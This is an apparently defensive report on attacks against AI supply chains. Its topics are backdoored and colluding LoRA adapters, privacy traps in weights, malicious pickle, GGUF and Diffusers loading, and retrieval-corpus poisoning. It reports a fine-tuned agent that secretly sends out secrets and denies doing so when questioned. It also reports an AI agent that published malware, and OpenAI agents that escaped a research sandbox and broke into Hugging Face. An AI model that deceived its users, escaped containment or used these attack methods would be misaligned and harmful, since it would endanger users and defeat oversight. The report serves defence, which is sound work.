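An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later clean training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that searches for trigger words that make the backdoor and the ordinary task push the model's weights in similar directions, so later training on the ordinary task is less likely to undo the backdoor. The researchers tested the method with a round of clean training on the original task, followed by training on programming and mathematics.

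Li and colleagues reran several attacks under uniform conditions and found that directly editing a few weights, which worked on earlier models, had less effect on modern open ones. Other researchers had transferred backdoors from one language to another almost perfectly in larger models, but this failed entirely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. An attack's success rate on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

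A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still try to overwrite the backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. They ran 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open model. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money.

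Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. The original remained fully active in about 15% and partly active in another 10%. In the other 19% or so, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's chosen action. The second step removed most of what was left. Training the model to carry on with the user's task reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action achieved this in 14 of 18.

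Backdoors were harder to remove when several were planted together. In models with two to four, the new backdoor the defender planted erased only about 36% of the originals. A defender who knew one of the triggers and trained directly against it also cleared the others in 52 out of 60 cases.

The method looks promising, but the experiments probably favour the defender. The team trained each model to produce a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, so that they could measure recognition. Original and defensive triggers of the same type shared a phrase, and in those pairs the original attack never survived the first step intact. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase. The TrojAI programme's conclusions were more cautious. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, and warn that defenders can't be certain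 a treated model is clean.

### Models that record their users' data

A tampered model can also expose the data used to fine-tune it. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built models whose weights record some of the examples used in fine-tuning. Anyone who can read the finished weights can recover those examples.

The method relies on simple algebra. Take one unit in a network, with input x, weights w and an adjustable constant b:

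h = max(0, w·x + b)

During training, software calculates how much the model's error, L, changes with h, and moves the weights a small step η in the direction that reduces the error. If an example x activates the unit, the changes are

Δw = −η (∂L/∂h) x and Δb = −η (∂L/∂h).

The attacker built the original model and knows its starting weights, so they can subtract these from the finished weights to get the changes, Δw and Δb. Dividing Δw by Δb cancels everything except x, the training example.

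Thousands of later updates would normally blur the record, so Feng and Tramèr designed each unit, which they call a data trap, to fire only once. They set the surrounding weights so that the first update is usually large enough to push w·x + b below zero for every later input. The unit then stays inactive and its weights stop changing. The trap fails if the model happens to classify the captured example correctly, because the update then goes in the wrong direction. With C categories, a trap works with probability about 1 − 1/C, or 90% for ten categories.

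In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures the researchers display are indistinguishable from the originals. Some are mixtures of two examples that activated the same trap. Larger models were harder to attack because a transformer (the design behind modern language models) processes text as separate tokens, while the attacker wants whole sentences. The researchers made groups of traps activate together for all the tokens of one input, and recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from BERT, an older language model, and from a transformer for images.

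An attacker who can only send questions to the finished model learns less, but can still tell with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data and, for simple models, can recover entire inputs. These backdoors also weaken differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. Developers often choose loose limits because real attacks usually reveal far less than the theory allows. Against a backdoored model, the attack revealed nearly as much as the theory allows.

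The experiments assume that the victim fine-tunes every weight and is building a classifier. Feng and Tramèr left adapters to future work, and traps in the base model could not record anything if only an adapter's weights changed. Calder would be at risk if it fully fine-tuned a tampered model to sort customers' emails and then published the result. A second paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a less ambitious attack that makes it easier to tell who was in the fine-tuning data. This attack works on common types of image and language model. As a first defence, the paper suggests that developers publish checksums of their models so that users can recognise an altered copy.

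### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r, where r, called the rank, is small. A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to r numbers, and B expands these back to 4,096. The maker also chooses α, which sets the strength of the correction. With r = 8 and α = 32, for example, the software multiplies BA by α/r = 4 before adding it.

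For r = 16, the arithmetic is:

- original matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- adapter: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 weights
- adapter as a share of the matrix: 131,072 / 16,777,216 = 0.78%

Many adapters change only some of a model's matrices, which makes them even smaller relative to the whole model. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that takes up 14 gigabytes, while an adapter for it takes up about 10 megabytes. Someone can therefore download and try a dozen adapters in an afternoon, and popular serving software can swap them while the model is running. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same project, reports that Hugging Face listed 1,909 adapters for this model in May 2025, of which 1,836 used LoRA.

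Because adapters are easy to try, people also trust suppliers they otherwise might not. Few users would pick a stranger's complete language model over one from a well-known laboratory, but a stranger may be the only supplier of an adapter for German customer service or for imitating a fictional character. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes users who merge such adapters into a model and deploy the result after little more than a quick check.

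Users would learn little by inspecting the file. A backdoored adapter can have the same size and layout as a clean one, and its 131,072 numbers per matrix are no more readable than the base model's. Users can compare a download of a well-known base model with the laboratory's release, but a stranger's adapter has no independent reference copy. Many users also merge the adapter permanently by storing W′ in place of W. The result looks like any other complete model, and nobody can separate out the adapter's contribution without the exact original W.

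### Combining a backdoor with a useful adapter

A malicious adapter has to do something useful, or nobody will install it. In 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained adapters for programming and mathematics and mixed in backdoor data equal to about 1% to 2% of the ordinary training set. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. With the programming adapter, the model did so in 85% of answers. That adapter scored almost the same on a programming test as a clean one (0.194 against 0.198).

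The researchers then looked for the backdoor inside the adapter. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Removing the feed-forward part of the mathematics adapter reduced the backdoor's success rate from 92.5% to 35% and left the mathematics score intact.

*LoRATK* uses this separation. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only the backdoor and affects only the feed-forward layers. They download other people's useful adapters, add the backdoor adapter's weights to each, and upload the combinations. They need the base model, the useful adapters and a small set of backdoor examples, but not the useful adapters' training data. Adding the backdoor to another adapter requires no further training, so one backdoor can spread through many adapters for different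 purposes.

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, respond negatively, or refuse to answer. The table gives their averages for the simple merge.

| Base model and task | Score with the useful adapter | Score after the merge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
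| Llama-3.1-8B, short programs | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense questions | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral-7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B, short programs | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

The researchers used a different kind of trigger for each base model, so the triggers may account for some of the difference between Llama and Mistral. Within each model, the damage varied by task. Llama without an adapter scored 70.4% on the commonsense questions, so a user who compared the infected adapter with the plain model would see a 14-point improvement and might well recommend it. The programming adapters lost a fifth of their score on Llama and more than two fifths on Mistral, so a careful user would probably choose a different adapter.

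On Llama, merging still did much less damage than training the useful adapter further on the backdoor examples. That training raised the attack success rate to 99.8% but cut the commonsense score to 41.3%. Another weakness of the simple merge is that it often produces an unusual combination of layers, which a hosting platform could flag. A more elaborate merge uses a common layout instead. On Mistral, it preserved more programming ability (26.3%), but the attack success rate on commonsense questions fell to 72.6%.

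*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes CBA, a method for making a backdoored copy of one popular adapter without its original training data. A language model writes plausible inputs for the adapter's task, and the adapter supplies the answers. Between 330 and 1,520 such examples were enough for the four adapters in the main experiments. The attacker adds a trigger and a malicious answer to up to about 30% of the examples and trains a heavily poisoned adapter.

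That adapter would be easy to notice, so the attacker blends its weights with those of the clean one. To set the proportions, Chen and colleagues scale each of the adapter's internal units up and down and measure how much its ordinary answers change. Units that matter less for the ordinary task get more of the poisoned weights. The attacker can change the proportions to make the backdoor stronger or less conspicuous without further training.

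| Adapter's task | Score before | Score after | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether text is safe | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General conversation | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masking personal data | 0.957 | 0.963 | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Answering medical questions | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |

The ordinary scores hardly changed, and two rose. The false trigger rates are less impressive, although most are far below those of the other methods Chen and colleagues tried. The conversation adapter was meant to produce negative, biased descriptions when the topic was Joe Biden, and the medical adapter to recommend a particular brand of medicine when the question mentioned a basketball player. Each also did this on about a third of the inputs that lacked its trigger. A backdoor that activates this often without its trigger barely meets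 the first condition of the definition, and users would start to notice it. The two adapters triggered by a fixed sentence had lower rates, probably because a model can recognise a sentence more precisely than a topic.

Quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory, doesn't make it safe from a malicious adapter. In these experiments, all four adapters were used with 8-bit or 4-bit base models, and the backdoors worked. However, the experiments didn't compare the same backdoor before and after quantization, and one planted at full precision might lose some strength if someone rounds the weights later.

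Adapters for image generators can also be backdoored. *When LoRA Betrays* describes one trained on a few pairs, each linking a trigger word to a picture the attacker chose. When a prompt contained the trigger word, the adapter produced the chosen picture in 99.8% of attempts, and it otherwise behaved like a clean adapter.

### An agent with a hidden policy

All these attacks on adapters depend on somebody typing the right word or raising the right topic. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski removed that requirement by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA so that the model's working environment was the trigger. The model behaved normally in an ordinary chat, but when it had a tool for running commands, it used its first turn to send a secret from its environment to an outside server, then answered the user's question without mentioning the theft.

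The researchers ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocked almost all outgoing traffic. The model sent the secret out through the one network service that remained open. It did this in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told it not to. In ten further trials, the researchers questioned it directly, and it never disclosed the behaviour. When they restricted the open service to approved destinations, the secret no longer got out.

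The training took about three hours on one Apple computer. The file contained only weights, so the usual advice about safe formats would not have helped. A trial conversation would not have helped either, because the trigger is absent until someone connects the tools. Calder's engineers would have to test the model with the tools and permissions it will have in service, using fake secrets.

The attack works only if the agent's software carries out commands without asking for confirmation, a secret is within reach, and there is some route to the outside. Many agents run this way, but an operator can change all three conditions without knowing anything about the weights. The experiment used a single, fairly small model that the researchers had trained themselves, so it does not show how many such models are in circulation.

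### Two harmless adapters that make a harmful model

Suppose Calder installs a second adapter, for a friendlier tone, and merges it with the German one. Software usually merges adapters by adding both corrections to the original weights. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) presents pairs of adapters that are safe separately but remove a model's safety training when merged. This is possible because the combined effect of two corrections on the model's behaviour isn't the sum of their separate effects, so two corrections that each leave refusals intact can disable them together.

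Ding trained both adapters at the same time, switching among three arrangements at every step. With only the first adapter active, the model learned to imitate Shakespeare's style and refuse harmful requests. With only the second active, it learned to do mathematics and refuse harmful requests. With both active, it learned to comply with harmful requests. An attacker could upload the two adapters as a set and recommend using them together.

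An automatic judge found no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests when any of three base models used a single adapter. With both adapters, it rated 98.2% to 100% of answers unsafe, while a second judge rated 80.4% to 91.1% unsafe. The adapters were trained on requests from the same set. On a different set, the second judge rated 47.8% to 68.6% of answers unsafe. Merging either adapter with an unrelated programming adapter caused no comparable loss of safety, so the effect depends on the specific pair.

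Whether these adapters contain a backdoor depends on what counts as a trigger. A definition limited to words and patterns in the input would exclude them, because nothing in the user's text activates the harmful behaviour. If a trigger can also be a situation, the presence of the partner adapter counts as one, and each adapter meets both conditions. The merged model is openly harmful rather than backdoored, because it complies with harmful requests from anyone and so doesn't meet the first condition.

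A platform that checks each upload separately will pass both adapters, and checking combinations quickly becomes impractical because 10,000 adapters form almost 50 million pairs. Calder has only one combination to test, and a basic safety test of the merged model would expose this pair. Such a test would miss the composite backdoors Ding cites from earlier research, which spread the malicious behaviour over several components and still need a trigger in the input.

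## Model files, datasets and packages that run code

If one of the downloaded files runs an attacker's program when it is loaded, testing Calder's merged model for unsafe answers comes too late to prevent the attack. Unlike a backdoor, a load-time attack needs neither a trigger nor a working model.

### How a model file can contain a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of them call functions, because Python can rebuild certain objects only by running code. The format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, normally saves them as pickle files inside a ZIP archive.

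Scanners search the instructions for dangerous functions, but attackers can evade them. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose creators deliberately broke the list of instructions partway through. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error at the break and missed the dangerous functions before it. Python follows the instructions in order, so it would have run the malicious part before reaching the break. The models seem to have been online for more than eight months, although they looked more like a test of the technique than an attempt to reach many people. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

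*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) reported a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no weights. Its size alone should have raised suspicion, since real language models usually take up gigabytes. Loading the file gave a remote attacker a command line on the user's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and each of the platform's scanners had either found no issue or not yet checked it.

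Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked such instructions when loading weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). But publishers can also include code openly. A new model design may need Python code that the standard libraries don't contain, so the publisher puts it in the repository and names it in a configuration file. Hugging Face's libraries should run this code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. This lets the publisher run any program on the user's computer, even before the library reads the weights.

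### Chat templates in GGUF files

Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that puts everything the software needs into one file. The file contains a description of the model, then a table showing where each tensor (a block of weights) begins and ends, then the weights. GGUF files usually contain quantized models, which Pillar Security says can be 50% to 75% smaller than the originals.

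The description includes the chat template, a small program written in the Jinja language. Before each reply, the software runs the template over the conversation to produce the exact text the model reads, with markers showing who wrote each part. A template can contain conditions and add text that never appears in the chat window, so an attacker can write one that inserts a false instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase.

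The template itself usually can't run commands on the computer. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the common GGUF programs process it in a restricted engine with no access to Python. The attacker has to rely on the model to pass the instruction to a user who follows it or to an agent that can run commands. Some other servers process templates with ordinary Jinja, where a malicious template may be able to run code directly.

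A template that reacts to a phrase looks to a user just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is much easier to remove. The user can set the software to use a template they have reviewed instead of the built-in one.

### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors format stores weights as plain numbers, with a description of each tensor and no executable code. Düzgün notes that its loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly, which prevents an attacker from appending a program. But a model download is normally a folder of files, and the format protects only the weights file.

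| Danger in a model download | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Yes, unless the user loads a pickle copy from the same folder |
| A program added after the weights | Yes |
| Python files named in the configuration | No, these are separate files |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | No, the template is a separate text file |
| A setup script the publisher asks users to run | No |
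| A backdoor in the weights | No |

### The Diffusers flaws

Until May 2026, a stranger's code could run in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, even with trust_remote_code off. Developers downloaded the library more than 8.1 million times in July 2026, according to The Hacker News.

Researchers at the security company Zafran found that Diffusers loaded a model in two separate requests. The first fetched the configuration file, which the library checked for custom code. The second fetched the repository's contents, which the library loaded without repeating the check, so any code in them that the first check had missed would run. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

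Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes several ways to exploit the gap. In one, the attacker changed the configuration between the first and second requests, so that the library checked one version and ran another. Another didn't depend on timing: if the user hadn't asked for custom code, the loader turned Python's empty value, None, into a file name and looked for None.py. The check didn't cover that file, so an attacker only had to include one in the repository. Three other variants had the same root cause, and one of them avoided the check when the user loaded a model from their own disk.

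Zafran measured the gap between the requests at about 0.3 seconds. That seems too short to be useful, but an attacker who controls a popular repository doesn't have to target a particular user. Suppose that new users start λ downloads per second and that the gap lasts g seconds. At any moment, an average of λg downloads are between their two requests, and a switch to a malicious configuration catches all of them. With 100,000 first-time downloads a day, an illustrative figure, λ is about 1.16 per second:

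λg = 1.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35

The attacker would catch about one user for every three switches. The check would block the code for anyone who started a download after a switch, so the attacker would want to restore the clean version quickly. Zafran made the same point about popular repositories but gave no number.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May, before Zafran published its full analysis on 27 July. Diffusers now runs the check at the step that loads the code. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and said Hugging Face had acknowledged it.

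### A false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

An attacker can bypass all these safeguards by persuading the user to run a program. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, researchers found an imitation on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation's description was almost identical to the original's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a setup script.

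The script displayed fake training output, then called a function that was named as if it verified a checksum but actually fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, the attack failed without a visible error.

Because the command was stored on another website, the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository. Pinning the repository to one version would therefore not have protected users. Checking the publisher would have worked, since the real model was under OpenAI's own account.

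The repository's popularity was no help in judging it. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script. Popularity is easy to fake on other platforms too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes accounts that gave one another's GitHub projects about 340,000 stars.

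### Packages that run before anyone uses them

Software packages are meant to run code, so no file format can prevent it, but they may run it earlier than a developer expects. Packages on npm, the main catalogue for JavaScript, can include a script that runs during installation. The malicious npm package trevlo used such a script to install a program for controlling the victim's computer (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer thinks the trevlo campaign may be linked to the Privacy Filter malware, because a website that delivered that malware also distributed a program that contacted the same control server as the trevlo campaign.

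The altered releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package ran whenever Python started. According to 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. After one bad release was reversed, the attacker published another through Microsoft's official account on PyPI, the Python package catalogue. The framework kept working because the malware installed the genuine earlier version. The malware also requested new access tokens from GitHub and from Microsoft's cloud services. Checking the publisher's name would have exposed the false Privacy Filter but not these releases, because they came from Microsoft's account.

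24 Chasa's article connects AI agents only with a break-in at a university server, although its headline attributes an attack on Microsoft to Chinese hackers using such agents. The article therefore isn't evidence that an AI agent published the package.

Attackers also use Hugging Face as storage for attacks that don't involve models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious npm package that downloaded its malware from the platform and later began sending stolen data to private datasets there. A company that uses Hugging Face every day would struggle to distinguish this traffic from its own.

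### The scan of 3,273,389 repositories

Düzgün's scan on 26 November 2026 covered every public model repository on Hugging Face. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that he examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. He found five malicious models, all in GGUF format. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so he found about one malicious model per 45,000 GGUF repositories.

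Two of the models came from Mir2k, the account behind the campaign in which the model printed a command for the user to run. Each file contained a remote-control trojan hidden after the last tensor, where GGUF software never reads. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which would defeat a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the trojan to remove any recognisable signature. Once started, the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

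Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates, and the models began to print the command. A user who had reviewed a model on 24 November and pinned that version would have avoided the command but still had the trojan on their disk, while a user who always took the latest version would have received both.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no trojan. If the user's latest message included the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

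Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

Reports differ on when Hugging Face removed the models. Düzgün found all five online on 27 November. Faisal wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them and that the download count had reached 2,807. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, gives the same count but dates the complete removal to 29 November. KIberblick found the models already disabled when it checked on 29 November. Hugging Face most likely removed them by 28 November, which would explain why the count didn't rise afterwards.

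Nobody has reported how many computers were infected, and neither total is a count of victims. One person can download a file several times, and loading it wasn't enough to infect a computer. Of the 2,428 downloads up to 27 November, 1,946 were of Mir2k's models, and some of those happened before the trigger existed.

A copy of one of timdedid's models also remained on Ollama, another service for sharing models, after the removal. KIberblick found it on 29 November under a different name, with 173 downloads, and identified it without downloading it by matching its hash to the one Düzgün had published.

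### An AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, a new account on Hugging Face published what it presented as a version of Meta's Llama model. The security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup, which summarises JFrog's findings, describes ARTEX as an offensive agent, one made to attack computer systems. ARTEX was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a third-party reseller. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

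The fake model combined the three methods described above. It had custom loading code, two malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to escape Jinja's restrictions. The code collected passwords and access tokens from the computer's settings and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

Current versions of the main libraries block all three methods by default, so the attack depended on users with old software or relaxed settings. Nguyen and colleagues rarely found the right safeguard in code that loads flagged models, so such an attack could still succeed.

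Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had uploaded it and posted the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, making the agent the first known victim. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model that contained only code, with no weights or pickle files. Pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The second model's code looked for storage locations and database settings that suggested it was meant for one particular model-serving platform.

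Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that data from a real victim had reached the attacker. The case shows that an agent can carry out most of an attack like this, although a person may have chosen the target and the method. JFrog could identify an agent as the author because the agent leaked its own records. Without those records, the files would have looked like any other attacker's, so there is no good way to tell how many malicious uploads come from AI agents.

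### The dataset that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that people upload, which exposes the platform itself to malicious uploads. Agents from OpenAI exploited this to break into the live service over the weekend of 11 July 2026. According to Elastic, they had escaped from a research sandbox at OpenAI and taken over another company's code sandbox, which they used as a base.

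The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the processing system. A loader accepted code supplied with a dataset, and the server treated the text of a configuration file as a template, which allowed that text to run as code. Both closely resemble the custom loading code and chat templates in model downloads. The agents collected credentials from the server that processed the dataset, then moved from it into several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

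Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its monitoring software connected unusual events across its servers. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published its disclosure five days later, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

People who download from Hugging Face most needed to know whether the agents had altered anything public. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It went further about its own software packages and container images, saying it had "verified clean" both. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports both claims as an absence of evidence, which hides the difference. The company made the statement about public models while it was still investigating, and the statement's reliability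 depends on how thoroughly the company could search millions of repositories that other people own and change.

The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and began to replace the credentials. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. A user who had recorded a model's hash before 11 July could compare it with the hash of a fresh download of the same version. If the two matched, the user would know that nobody had changed the file, without having to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

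## Corrupted retrieval corpora

A corrupted retrieval corpus contains a document that somebody planted or altered to make an AI system give the answer they want. Calder could verify every model file and package it downloads and still give customers false advice, because its assistant also retrieves manuals and forum posts that other people wrote.

A model trained on poisoned data stays poisoned until somebody retrains or replaces it. A planted document in a retrieval corpus does not change the model's weights, so deleting it can end the attack the same day. Deletion fails if the content has already spread. For example, the software may have cached an answer based on the document, another team may have copied the corpus, an agent may have written the document's claim into its notes, or a planted wiki edit may have entered a training snapshot.

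### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often of about 100 words.
2. An encoder, a smaller model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The software scores every passage by its similarity to the question, often with the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results.
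4. The k passages with the highest scores go into the model's input beside the question.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true.

Suppose a customer asks what pressure a C20 boiler should show when cold. The right answer is 1.2 bar, and an attacker wants the assistant to say 2.5 bar. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector in this example has only two numbers, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6).

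| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted post: repeats the question, then says 2.5 bar | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94 |
| Manufacturer's manual: 1.2 bar | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 |
| Honest forum post: 1.2 bar | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86 |
| Returns policy | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32 |

With k = 2, the assistant would normally retrieve the manual and the honest post. The planted post pushes out the honest one, so the model receives each pressure once and has to choose between them. A second planted post scoring above 0.90 would push out the manual too, leaving only the false figure.

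The planted text therefore has to meet two conditions. The search must retrieve it, and it must then change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built an attack around these conditions. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for this design.)

### Five planted texts among millions

Each poisoned text in PoisonedRAG combines a copy of the target question, which gets the text retrieved, with a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that states the false answer as fact. The attacker doesn't need to see the corpus, the encoder or the model that will answer.

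Zou and colleagues tested the two parts of the planted texts separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a corpus of Wikipedia passages. Texts containing only a copy of the question were always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false statement were retrieved about half the time, and the attack produced the false answer 69% of the time. Texts containing both parts produced it 97% of the time.

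The researchers planted five texts for each target question and gave the model the five top-ranked passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on a corpus of 2.7 million passages, 99% on one of 5.2 million and 91% on one of 8.8 million. On a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, the success rates were between 94% and 100%. A larger corpus offers little protection, because the planted texts only have to outrank the few legitimate passages closest to the question.

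Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the attack either. The system retrieved the planted texts for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and they changed none of the answers.

Zou and colleagues also tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rates with PaLM 2 only to 87%, 93% and 79%.
- Filtering by perplexity failed because a language model had written the false statements in fluent prose.
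- Removing exact duplicates had no effect, since each planted text was worded differently.
- Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped most, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, the 5.2-million-passage corpus.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old. The set-up also favoured the attacker. With five planted texts and five retrieved (k = 5), the model often received only planted texts. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) objects that this tests whether a model follows the only evidence it has, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence.

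### One document against newer models

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B with 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's claim appeared in 96 answers with five planted texts, 60 with one, and 17 with none. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did hardly better, with the claim appearing in 95 answers with five planted texts and 57 with one.

A single planted passage usually has to compete with accurate ones, so later attacks are also designed to discredit those. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which the planted passage claims that sources giving the correct answer are out of date. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) adds an explanation of how the supposed mistake arose. In its example, a television season has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the answer 24. The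 planted passage says that some lists give 23 because they counted a two-part finale as one episode.

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared several such attacks on eight models, using only questions that each system had answered correctly beforehand. The table gives the attack success rates on Natural Questions for six of the models, with one planted text and k = 5.

| Model | False answer stated as fact (PoisonedRAG) | Correct answer called outdated (CorruptRAG) | Correct answer explained away (DenialRAG) | Instruction to give the false answer |
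|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 83% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

Newer models aren't consistently safer. GPT-5.5 followed the planted instruction much less often than GPT-5.2 did, but it accepted the claim that the correct answer was outdated almost as often. That weakness may be hard to train away, because companies use retrieval so that a model will use new information over what it learned in training.

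These percentages may be somewhat high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any answer that contained the false claim, even if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong had a second model judge all 100 of their answers, 60 of which had appeared to be successful attacks. It classified only 35 as endorsing the false answer and nine as uncertain. Korn used a stricter rule, counting an answer only if it gave the false claim and left out the correct one. CorruptRAG still succeeded against GPT-5-mini on 83.0% of 921 questions, the same rate as in the table, so looser scoring probably doesn't explain that result.

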